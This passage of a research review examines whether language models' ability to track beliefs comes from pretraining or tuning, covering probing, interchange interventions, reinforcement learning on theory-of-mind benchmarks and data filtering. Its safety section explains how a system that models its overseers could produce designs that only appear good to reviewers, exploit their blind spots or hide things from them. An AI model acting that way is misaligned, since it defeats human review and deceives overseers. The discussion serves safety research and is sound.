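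Tuning made characters' beliefs easier to decode, especially in the smaller Llama 2 models. The table compares the best layers of each base model and its chat version, and shows how often each model itself answered both the true belief and false belief versions of a story correctly.

| Llama 2 model | Gain in probe accuracy from tuning | Base model's own answers | Chat model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
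| 7 billion | 20.0 points | 44% | 55% |
| 13 billion | 11.2 points | 35% | 47% |
| 70 billion | 5.0 points | 78% | 56% |

Probes on the 7-billion-parameter chat model were more accurate than probes on the 13-billion-parameter base model, so tuning improved decoding more than nearly doubling the model's size did. The gains from tuning shrank as model size increased, which suggests that pretraining alone already enables larger models to represent beliefs well, though these models also have less room to improve.

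Bortoletto and colleagues report that SFT raised probe accuracy by up to 26 points in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, but much of that gain may come from the probe no longer failing, not from the model representing beliefs more clearly. The tuned model only matched the largest Pythia base model, at about 60%, so the probe on the untuned 6.9-billion-parameter model must have scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers saw below-chance scores mostly in early layers and attribute them to overfitting, in which the probe learns accidental features of its training stories.

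### Whether the probes measure beliefs

A probe can also do well by memorising. Each hidden state in the largest Llama 2 model has 8,192 numbers, which gives the probe many weights to fit. The researchers shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn, and accuracy fell to chance. They also reduced each hidden state to its main directions of variation and retrained the probes on these far fewer numbers. The Llama 2 probes kept most of their accuracy.

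These controls rule out memorisation, but a probe could still pick up wording that happens to go with a character's belief. Adding ten random tokens to the statement, or a second statement from an unrelated story, also made the belief probes less accurate. They were more accurate when the story stated Noor's initial belief. None of these changes lowered the accuracy of probes for the facts by much.

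Probing does not fully avoid the problem of elicitation either. The prompt ends with the statement about the milk, and pretraining gives a base model no particular incentive to evaluate that statement by then unless doing so helps predict what comes next. A chat model has had much more training in assessing statements. Tuning could therefore make Noor's belief easier to read at that token, even if both versions can infer it when the text requires it.

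Models don't always use the beliefs that probes can decode from their hidden states, and the 70-billion-parameter models show this most clearly. Probes were slightly more accurate on the chat version than on the base version, yet the chat version scored 22 points lower on the questions. The 7-billion-parameter base model scored exactly 44% on true belief stories, on false belief stories and on both together, and did so again on two other tasks. This suggests a habit such as always favouring the same answer option. Even so, probes could decode some information about the character's belief from the model's hidden states.

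One way to test whether a model uses the beliefs decoded from its hidden states is to change those states and see whether its answers change. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* and saw dramatic changes in theory-of-mind performance. Bortoletto and colleagues criticise that study for covering only tuned models. In their own experiment, they added a steering vector computed from the difference between desired and undesired answers. This raised the largest Llama 2 base model's score from 78% to 95% and its chat version's score from 56% to 89%.

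It is less clear that the vector acts on beliefs. The researchers also tested it on control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. The 13-billion-parameter base model rose from 52% to 85% on these stories, the same gain as on the true belief stories. They take this as evidence that steering does no harm, but it could equally mean that the vector improves answers to this kind of question in general.

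### Copying part of one run into another

An interchange intervention gives more specific evidence about what a model uses. The researcher runs the model on two passages, copies part of a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Steele and colleagues paired passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" with passages in which the colour is red. If copying one small component from the red run into the blue run makes the model answer "red", that component controls the colour in the answer.

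They found the component with a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which keeps the model fixed and searches for a small set of directions R in the hidden state. The intervention is

h_new = h_blue + R Rᵀ (h_red − h_blue),

where the columns of R are perpendicular and have length one. The formula replaces the part of the blue state that lies along those directions and leaves everything else alone. For beliefs the search used eight directions, out of the thousands in a hidden state.

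The useful step is to take directions found with one kind of question and try them on another:

transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of random directions) / (effect on the original question − effect of random directions).

A transfer of 1 means that the directions control both answers equally well, and 0 means that they do no better than random ones.

The test passages gave both the colour Anna believed the cup to be and its real colour. In base models from three families, directions found with questions about her belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with transfers of roughly 0.9. Steele and colleagues call this component the value slot. It holds a colour but does not determine whether that colour is the one Anna believes the cup to be or its real one.

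That choice happens at the end of the question, through a second component that the researchers call the router. To find it, they used a separate passage about someone's belief, with a different object and colour, such as Tom believing that a bowl is green. They copied a component of that passage's final hidden state into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with the real colour, red. In every case the answer became "blue", the colour in Anna's belief, rather than "green", as it would have if the component carried a colour. A router for reality had the opposite effect, and neither router could produce much of the other's effect.

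The search could in principle find directions that change the answer when researchers alter them but that the model doesn't use in normal runs. To test for this, Steele and colleagues removed each router from normal runs without copying anything in. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accuracy on beliefs fell from 96% to 0% and accuracy on reality from 100% to 2%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the routers, at least on these passages.

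### The same components before and after tuning

For Qwen2.5-7B, Steele and colleagues ran these tests on both the base and instruct versions.

| Measurement | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about belief, without intervention | 82% | 93% |
| Correct answers about reality, without intervention | 98% | 99% |
| Transfer of the value slot between belief and reality | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cases in which each router selects the right kind of answer | 100% | 100% |
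| Largest effect of a router on the wrong kind of answer | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The tuned model answered more accurately, but its components were organised in almost the same way as the base model's. The researchers also compared the two models' value slots directly. Two searches on the same model from different random starting points do not find exactly the same directions, but the tuned model's slot matched the base model's as closely as two such searches match each other. This is the main support for their claim that tuning leaves first-order representations unchanged.

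Tuning may have changed how stated and inferred beliefs share the slot. Some passages state a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", while others, such as the one about Carol and the two painters, require the model to infer it. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the base model's answer in 99% of cases, so the model was using what the text says she saw even before tuning. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe a possible mechanism in which the model looks back to the observed character's action and updates the observer's belief, but they studied only a tuned model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

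In base models, directions found with stated beliefs mostly controlled inferred beliefs too, and vice versa, with transfers between 0.74 and 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer from stated to inferred beliefs was only 0.47, while transfer from inferred to stated beliefs was still 0.89. Steele and colleagues suggest that tuning adds something to inferred beliefs that stated ones lack. This would fit a model that has become better at working out beliefs from what characters see.

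This explanation is plausible but rests on one tuned model. The test had 72 items, so sampling error is about 12 points either way, too small to explain the drop. A tuned OLMo 2 model had nearly equal transfer in both directions. This shows that a tuned model can lack the asymmetry, but because the researchers did not run the test on the base version, it doesn't show whether tuning changed OLMo 2.

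An asymmetry of this size can also appear without instruction tuning. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) repeated the test with counterfactual passages, which describe how things would be if circumstances were different, in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. For the Qwen2.5-14B base model, transfer was 0.33 from stated to inferred values and 0.86 from inferred to stated. The difference disappeared in a Mistral model, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from it.

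The same study found that the mechanism also handles contexts other than beliefs. In three base models with about 3 billion parameters, directions that selected one kind of context, such as a belief, a painting, a past event or a hypothetical, also worked for the others. On a scale from random directions (0) to full control (1), average transfer was between 0.71 and 0.89. A general mechanism for keeping contexts separate, such as the colours in a portrait and the real ones, would help a model predict many kinds of text, which makes it easier to see how pretraining could produce it.

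This component alone is not enough for theory of mind. Pythia-2.8B had the highest transfer, but the Pythia models score at chance on the 192-passage test. On the story about Carol, Pythia-2.8B favoured the colour mentioned last. A model can distinguish a belief from reality when the text labels both, yet still be unable to infer the belief from what a character saw.

### How decoding can improve without new machinery

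In at least one case, tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, asked Llama-7B and three tuned versions which object was in which box. They found 72 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, that could do the task alone as well as the whole base model. The same heads reached 97% of the full model's accuracy in a version tuned on conversations, and 88 to 89% in two versions tuned on arithmetic. The arithmetic models used more heads, 175 in all, but the additional heads did the same kinds of work. Copying the output of an arithmetic model's object-fetching heads into the base model raised the base model's accuracy to the tuned model's level. Conversation tuning hardly improved accuracy (66% to 67%), so the evidence that tuning strengthens the mechanism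 comes from the arithmetic models.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar reuse for factual truth. Probes trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base model could tell true statements from false ones using the instruct version's hidden states about as accurately as probes trained on the instruct version itself (96% and 95% for statements about cities). Hidden states copied from base to tuned models almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed, so tuning had also added something new. By contrast, adding the instruct model's own "refusal direction" made it refuse every harmless request in a test, while adding the base model's direction produced refusals only 8% of the time. Reuse is therefore common but not universal, so researchers have to check separately whether it holds for beliefs.

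Better decoding after tuning is compatible with reuse because a probe's accuracy depends on how strong a signal is as well as where it lies. Suppose that hidden states for "matches Noor's belief" and "does not match" have averages of m and −m along one direction, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. The best probe then has an accuracy of

Φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If tuning raises m/s from 0.4 to 1.0 (invented figures), accuracy rises from 66% to 84% although the direction is the same. Accuracy would also rise if the tuned model used the same steps but inferred the right belief in more stories.

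The probing and interchange results are consistent, but the experiments don't yet test the same thing. Bortoletto and colleagues trained a new probe for every model, so their results can't show whether the base and chat versions of Llama 2 store beliefs along the same direction. A simple test would be to apply the base model's probe to the chat model, as Du and colleagues did for facts. Steele and colleagues compared the directions, but mostly for beliefs that the text states outright, whereas Noor's belief has to be inferred.

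The interchange method also requires a model that already answers well, so it can't compare base and tuned models where tuning seems to matter most. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, second-order beliefs use the same value slot as first-order ones, with transfers of 0.90 and 1.00. The base version answers the plain second-order question too poorly to be tested this way. A 14-billion-parameter base model, given solved examples about deception, did have a separate router for second-order beliefs, so this component can exist before post-training. But that result comes from one model on one kind of passage, and it doesn't show what changed between the 7-billion-parameter versions.

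All of these passages follow a few templates, with short names and usually colours. BigToM is more varied, but it is only one collection, and the probing study covers two older model families. The "slot" is also easier to find than to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe identified with perfect accuracy, from the colour word alone, whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality, but the directions that controlled the answer did not depend on that distinction.

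A component that controls one answer may not control other answers that depend on the same information. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing the directions that controlled the reported colour always changed that colour but never who got the object. In Falcon3-3B, the same intervention changed the recipient about half the time. A value slot that determines how a model completes "Sean thinks the book is in the" might therefore have little effect on the model's prediction of where Sean will look.

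## Training models directly on social reasoning

If post-training can build a general ability to reason about beliefs, training on questions about beliefs should be one of the surest ways to do it. Since 2025, several teams have tried this with published collections of theory-of-mind questions. A higher score on new questions from the same collection is weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may have learned patterns specific to that collection. Improvement on collections the model never trained on is stronger evidence.

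Nearly all of these experiments began with models that were already tuned. They can show whether more post-training adds a general skill, but not how much of a tuned model's existing score came from pretraining.

### What a reward can teach

Most of the teams used reinforcement learning with a program that checks the final answer. In the usual version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's reward r becomes an advantage,

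A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers in the required format and gets 2 points for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one. If two are right, the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

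The method can therefore only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it may draw out an existing ability. But it rewards a correct answer equally whether the model reached it by sound reasoning, a shortcut or a lucky guess. Over many updates, the model can come to rely on a strategy that it hardly used before, whether or not that strategy involves beliefs.

### Gains that did not transfer

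Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a tuned model. They trained it on three collections, separately and in every combination, with 900 questions from each:

- HiToM has computer-generated stories in which five people move an object around. Its questions go up to the fourth order, such as where Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the orange is.
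- FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss information.
- ExploreToM has stories that a search program designed to be hard for language models.

The researchers used OpenToM, a collection of longer stories written by a language model, only for testing. They also excluded from training the FANToM questions that require a list of everyone who knows a particular fact.

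| Test | Before training | Trained on HiToM | Trained on FANToM | Trained on ExploreToM | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 44.4% | 82.9% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 81.2% |
| FANToM | 27.0% | 18.5% | 91.5% | 14.5% | 92.0% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 56.9% | 54.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| FANToM lists | 43.0% | 45.8% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 41.8% |

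Training on a collection raised the score on that collection by an average of about 65 percentage points for FANToM, 35 for HiToM and 22 for ExploreToM. The untrained scores in the table come from a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, but ExploreToM's gain is measured from 60.5%, the untrained model's score without that prompt. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. With 600 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so there is little sign that training changed performance on OpenToM.

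The failure on the list questions is more surprising because they cover the same kind of conversation as the FANToM training questions. A model that had learned to keep track of who heard what should have improved on both. Instead, the model trained on FANToM scored 91.5% in the format it was trained on and slightly below the untrained model on the list questions.

### Why fourth-order questions became easy

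The skill extended to fourth-order questions, though in an odd way. The researchers had left these questions out of the main HiToM training set to test whether it would.

| HiToM questions | Before training | Trained on orders 1 to 3 | Trained on order 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 65.8% | 73.3% | 35.0% |
| Second-order | 48.3% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Third-order | 29.2% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
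| Fourth-order | 34.2% | 94.2% | 85.8% |

After training on the first three orders, the model did better on questions with more nested beliefs, although a model that had learned to follow beliefs about beliefs should do best on first-order questions. Training only on the hardest questions nearly halved its score on the easiest. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned patterns in how the program builds HiToM's stories.

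Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a shortcut that could explain the fourth-order scores. A model can answer 99% of HiToM's third- and fourth-order questions correctly if it ignores everyone in the question except the first person named and gives the object's location when that person left. But the same rule normally works on first-order questions too, and Sarangi and Salam's model did worst on those, so it probably hadn't learned exactly this rule.

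These methods work even on very small models. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and trained them on 3,200 questions from HiToM and ExploreToM. On fourth-order questions, which were again missing from the training set, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 24% to 86% with reinforcement learning and to 88% with SFT on the answers alone. The 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its HiToM score with reinforcement learning while its written answers became 88% shorter, so the gain evidently did not depend on working through the story in writing.

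These models did improve on one collection they had not trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on ToMi rose from 55% to 74% with reinforcement learning and 81% with SFT. But ToMi's stories closely resemble HiToM's. In both, people enter rooms, move objects between containers and leave. Lu and colleagues suggest that such collections may contain exploitable patterns and that SFT may activate reasoning skills from pretraining, and their results fit both explanations.

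### Training on questions without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts before training anything. They showed a language model a sample of questions from each collection and asked it to propose simple rules for guessing the answers. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions, counting it as a shortcut if

accuracy of the rule − accuracy of guessing ≥ 20 percentage points

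and the difference was statistically significant. "Guessing" here means choosing at random or always giving the most common answer, whichever does better. They also measured how well surface features, such as an option's length, predicted whether it was correct.

Four of the eight collections failed: HiToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi. These include all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets. Some of the rules are more damaging than others. For ToMi, one rule is to name the last container when the question asks where the object really is, which is how anyone should answer that question. In FANToM, by contrast, a rule of answering "yes" whenever a person's name appears in a short extract of the conversation correctly answers 85% of the questions about whether that person knows something.

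Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its version for images and video, both tuned models, on the four collections that passed. On the stories in OpenToM, SFT raised accuracy from 46.4% to 83.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.1%, 6.0 points more than SFT. On ToMATO, a collection of conversations between role-playing models, reinforcement learning beat SFT by 2.08 points. For tasks that combine video and text, the paper's text reports an advantage of 10.55 points, but the scores in its table give an average advantage of 7.45.

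The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models trained with it reasoned in writing before they answered and the SFT models did not. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, accuracy on OpenToM was 78.7%, lower than with SFT, so the benefit came from combining reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

The researchers' tests of transfer vary in difficulty. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, including a control experiment in which they trained it on ExploreToM despite that dataset's shortcuts.

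| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first-order | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| ToMATO, first-order | ToMATO, second-order | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| ExploreToM | HiToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% |

The largest gains are in the first two rows, where the test comes from the same collection as the training data but uses a higher order of belief. Sarangi and Salam's model scored 94% on such a test but had not learned a general skill. Zhong and colleagues also moved stories to new settings, such as a hospital or a museum, and accuracy hardly fell. But each story kept its original logic, so this test is also easier than one from an unfamiliar collection.

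Only the tests on a different collection from the training data are as hard as Sarangi and Salam's. In those tests, reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised scores by 2.9 points on ToMATO and 9.0 on ExploreToM. Training directly on those collections raised scores by 22.5 and 32.3 points, so about an eighth of the possible gain carried over to ToMATO and just over a quarter to ExploreToM. Sarangi and Salam found roughly no carryover. The control experiment suggests that cleaner training data is part of the reason for the difference, since the same method made the model worse at HiToM when it trained on ExploreToM. The two teams also used different algorithms and amounts of data, so shortcuts may not account for the whole difference.

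### Harder questions and richer rewards

The best transfer so far comes from a small set of difficult questions. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, had experts write 800 questions designed to defeat shortcuts and trained tuned Qwen3 models on 700 of them. Besides checking the answer, they used other models to reward reasoning that moved in order from social cues to mental states and stayed faithful to the story. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all six collections that it had not trained on, but by very different amounts:

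- SimpleToM, which tests whether a model uses what it knows about a character's mental state: 62% to 97%
- MotiveBench, on people's motives: 69% to 88%
- HiToM: 55% to 71%
- EmoBench, on emotions: 59% to 70%
- TactfulToM, on white lies: 47% to 51%
- SocialIQa: 77% to 78%

Rewarding correct answers alone produced about four fifths of the average improvement at this size and about half in a 4-billion-parameter model. The other models' judgements therefore also contributed, perhaps partly by passing on knowledge from larger systems.

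These results are hard to explain as patterns memorised from one collection, but they could still mostly reflect better use of what the models already knew. On SimpleToM, where the gain was largest, GPT-5's score rose from 74% to 99% without this training under a condition labelled "MS", apparently a reminder of the character's mental state. The MotiveBench gain overstates the benefit of training because the untrained model had scored 79% with its reasoning switched off.

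*TimeHC-RL* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also found little improvement on SocialIQa, even with 2,000 SocialIQa questions in the training data for a tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The best method raised the model's SocialIQa score only from 77% to 78%, but raised its ExploreToM score from 45% to 94%. People score about 84% on SocialIQa, so there was less room to improve. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model learns procedures for tracking objects and people from this training much more readily than it learns why people do things, something it could learn from ordinary text.

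Training can also teach a model to connect beliefs with actions. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) asked tuned models to write an if-then rule before each answer. For the story about Noor, one rule was that if she believed the pitcher held oat milk, she would use it to make the latte. Asking for a rule raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 52.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning with rules raised it to 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free reasoning and 66.7% for supervised fine-tuning on answers. The test questions were new but came from the same four collections as the training data, so these scores don't measure transfer to other collections.

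The results also depended on the starting model. On OpenToM, rule-based reinforcement learning left the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models at about 54%, close to chance for two-answer questions, but raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 54% to 90%. The data and rewards were the same, so the larger model must have started with something the smaller ones lacked.

### General reasoning training

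Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code might improve social reasoning indirectly, but its main effect on the 192-passage test seems to be a stronger bias from the word "thinks". *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-tuned model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary tuned model built on the same base. R1 scored higher on ToMBench, a broad test of social understanding (80% vs. 76%), but lower on ToMATO (75% vs. 78%) and much lower on HiToM (55% vs. 69%).

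Gong and colleagues attribute the HiToM result to overlong reasoning, because most of R1's wrong answers there were about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. But they limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about the same length in English text, so the limit may have cut some of those answers off. Hou and colleagues found that R1 got about 70% of HiToM's third- and fourth-order questions right, twice GPT-4o's score, which also suggests that Gong and colleagues' test conditions lowered R1's accuracy.

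De Haan and colleagues tested the same Claude model with reasoning on and off. On their new versions of Ullman's altered stories, it earned 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without. It scored zero in both settings on stories where the object sits in plain view, such as on top of a chest. Reasoning made the model more reliable on stories it could already sometimes solve, but didn't help with those it always got wrong.

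### Whether the gains help in conversation

Higher scores on these collections have so far brought little benefit to people who use the models. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on theory-of-mind questions with SFT and reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o with SFT alone. GPT-4o was already tuned, and the Llama model probably was too, since it could hold counselling conversations before this training. Neither method significantly improved how well the models helped simulated users with mathematics, code or documents. The 100 people who talked to the models about problems such as a job crisis did not consistently prefer the trained versions.

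### What base models would add

The only evidence here from base models is a remark by Zhong and colleagues. They chose instruct versions to save training time, and report that the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 reached the same accuracy with longer training, but give no scores. If the remark is right, pretraining (including any instructions in its data) and a few thousand belief questions are enough for a model to do well on these collections without general instruction tuning. The remark does not show whether the skill would transfer as well from a base model. Researchers could find out by giving the base and instruct versions the same training and testing both on an unfamiliar collection and on the 192 passages.

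At the sizes tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, post-training can do more than set the format of an answer. It can train even a very small model to use a procedure that it did not use reliably before. But the gains shrink quickly as the test moves away from the training material, and the gains that extend furthest seem to come at least partly from better use of knowledge the model already had. No study has yet shown that post-training can build a general theory of mind in a model that lacked one. The failures do not rule out that ordinary instruction tuning could help to build one, because its data are far more varied than the questions Sarangi and Salam used, which numbered at most 2,700 and came from three collections.

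## Whether pretraining on human text can avoid modelling people

Some AI safety researchers would prefer powerful AI systems to know little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant called for more work on systems without "human models", meaning models of what people value, approve of or do. If they are right, developers need to know which phase of training teaches a language model about people, because they would have to change that phase.

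### The case against human models

One argument for avoiding models of people is that they can make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network and engineers review the design before it is built. If the system knows nothing about people, it cannot aim for the engineers' approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. A system with an accurate model of the engineers may find designs that only look good to them, so their judgement is no longer an independent test.

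If good designs always look good, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | looks good) = P(good) / [P(good) + P(bad) × P(looks good | bad)].

As an invented example, suppose half of all designs are good and 5% of the bad ones look good. A design that passes review is then good 95% of the time. If knowledge of the engineers raises the share of bad designs that look good to 50%, a design that passes review is good only 67% of the time.

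Another argument is that a system that goes wrong can do more harm if it can predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". False belief tasks are most relevant to safety here, since a system that hides something from an overseer has to track what the overseer has seen, as a reader does with Sean. Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that detailed models of people might have experiences that matter morally.

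Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard these arguments as decisive, and they acknowledge the drawbacks of avoiding human models. Without a model of people, it is hard to specify what they want and hard to put a system to good use. Such a system may also perform worse at tasks where human thinking is worth copying. Even abstract tasks can carry information about the people who set them.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models to predict the moves in chess games between people. When a player was in check and had at least two legal replies, the model's preferred legal reply matched the player's choice 68% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Much of this accuracy comes from knowing good chess, but a model that predicts players also gains from learning their habits. Marosi and Antal's Othello models learned from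 randomly generated legal games, which contain no player habits.

### What each view implies

If pretraining gives language models the ability to model people, developers can't remove it by leaving out dialogue training. They would have to change the data, the scale or the domain. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences, show that developers can change the domain, but these models can't hold a conversation.

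If tuning supplies theory-of-mind ability, a developer could stop after pretraining and keep a strong text predictor that is safer in this respect. The protection would be limited, because anyone with access to the weights could do the tuning later. It would be weaker if the base model already has the ability but doesn't show it. Base models have already answered second-order questions correctly when given step-by-step prompts.

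Even if pretraining supplies all of a model's knowledge of people, preference training could change what the model uses that knowledge for. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of. A base model may know just as much about what raters like, but next-token training doesn't reward it for pleasing them. This difference is relevant to the essay's concern about audits, which applies mainly to systems optimised for human approval.

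If the scores reflect verbal patterns, they are weak evidence for or against a model's ability to model people. A model could pass by matching a familiar plot and be unable to track what a real overseer knows. It could also fail because of the word "thinks" and still know a great deal about people. Hu and colleagues also point out that people attribute goals and feelings without being asked, even to moving shapes in a simple animation, whereas models often need a prompt to reason about minds. A question about where Sean thinks the book is therefore cannot show whether a system considers its overseer's beliefs unprompted.

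### Whether the ability is unavoidable

Pretraining on human text does not always produce the ability to track beliefs, since every Pythia model and the smallest OLMo 2 model scored at chance. But those models were small or had seen relatively little text, so their scores do not show that developers can avoid the ability in a model large enough to be useful. A model that cannot track beliefs because it is weak in general is not a safe alternative to a strong one.

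A better test would compare models that are equally good at everything else. Marosi and Antal do this using what they call background loss, the prediction error on text unrelated to the skill in question. If two language models had the same background loss and only one could pass false belief tasks, that would show that a model can reach that level of general competence without the ability. The comparison between Pythia and OLMo 2 does not hold background loss fixed. Rivière and colleagues therefore conclude only that exposure to language was not enough for robust reasoning about minds in the models they tested.

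Larger models score higher on theory-of-mind tests, so a developer is unlikely to build a capable model that can't model people by accident. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73% at the end of pretraining, and the leading laboratories' models are far more capable. A developer who wanted a capable model without this ability would probably have to remove something on purpose.

### Inferring who wrote a text

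False belief scores are also a narrow measure of how well a model understands people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that social competence also depends on norms, conventions and common ground, which their test doesn't cover. Trott and colleagues say the false belief task probably requires other abilities and may not measure theory of mind accurately even in people. A model could fail the task and still infer an author's age, knowledge or goals from a page of text, which might be more useful for manipulation than tracking false beliefs.

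Human text contains the clues a model needs to infer its writers' traits. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses essays and social media posts whose writers had separately reported traits such as age, gender, politics and personality, on the grounds that style can reveal them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats language models' ability to infer such traits on a large scale as well established, but reports that six frontier models misjudged an author's age with poorly calibrated confidence. It also cites an audit of eleven models whose accuracy at attributing quotations varied widely with race and gender. A model may therefore rely on stereotypes about authors, which is still a way of modelling people, though not an accurate one.

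Models also differ in how well they do this. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. But GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic as the source of 93% of the texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 99%, so their answers gave little information about most authors.

These studies use tuned models, so they cannot show what pretraining contributes. The direct evidence from untuned models is older and simpler. Andreas's small network inferred which type of author had written an invented article, and Radford's network learned to track whether a reviewer liked a product. The study of bargaining and other games is stronger evidence, since base models usually predicted people's choices over several rounds better than their tuned versions did. Predicting how somebody will react to a low offer is human modelling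 in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

Pretraining may also teach more about authors than about false beliefs, because an author's knowledge and habits affect words throughout a document. In the earlier invented example, tracking characters' mistaken beliefs lowered the average loss by 0.000006 per token. If inferring the author's knowledge and habits lowered it by 0.001 (also invented), the incentive would be about 170 times as large. Removing every false belief story from the training text would leave the incentive to model authors in place.

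### What filtering has removed from other models

Developers can try to keep a capability out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. The clearest success is with biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their stronger filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on a test of related biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training methods could.

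Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual medical tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

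Other results suggest that missing knowledge returns easily when a model is trained on the relevant data. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles after training on only 100,000 tokens of them, about the length of a novel. Adding training against medical knowledge during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little. Loss on medical text may recover sooner than the ability to answer hard questions, which could explain part of the contrast with O'Brien and colleagues' results. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), however, a modest gap remained after filtered and unfiltered models received the same fine-tuning. The filtered model's predictions for viral proteins had a correlation with laboratory measurements that was 0.063 lower.

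Marosi and Antal tested how much of a skill a model learns without seeing an example of it. They trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. When first shown positions with a check, these models ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies 65 to 68% of the time, almost as often as models with normal training (68 to 71%). They were much worse at telling which replies were legal. The models had evidently learned which moves make sense, but not the rule that a player must get out of check.

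The same study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data filtered to keep documents about the programming language Rust at 3% of their usual share. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at other text. When training continued on the full data, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In chess and web text, this relearning also took less training as models improved in general.

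### Why beliefs are harder to filter

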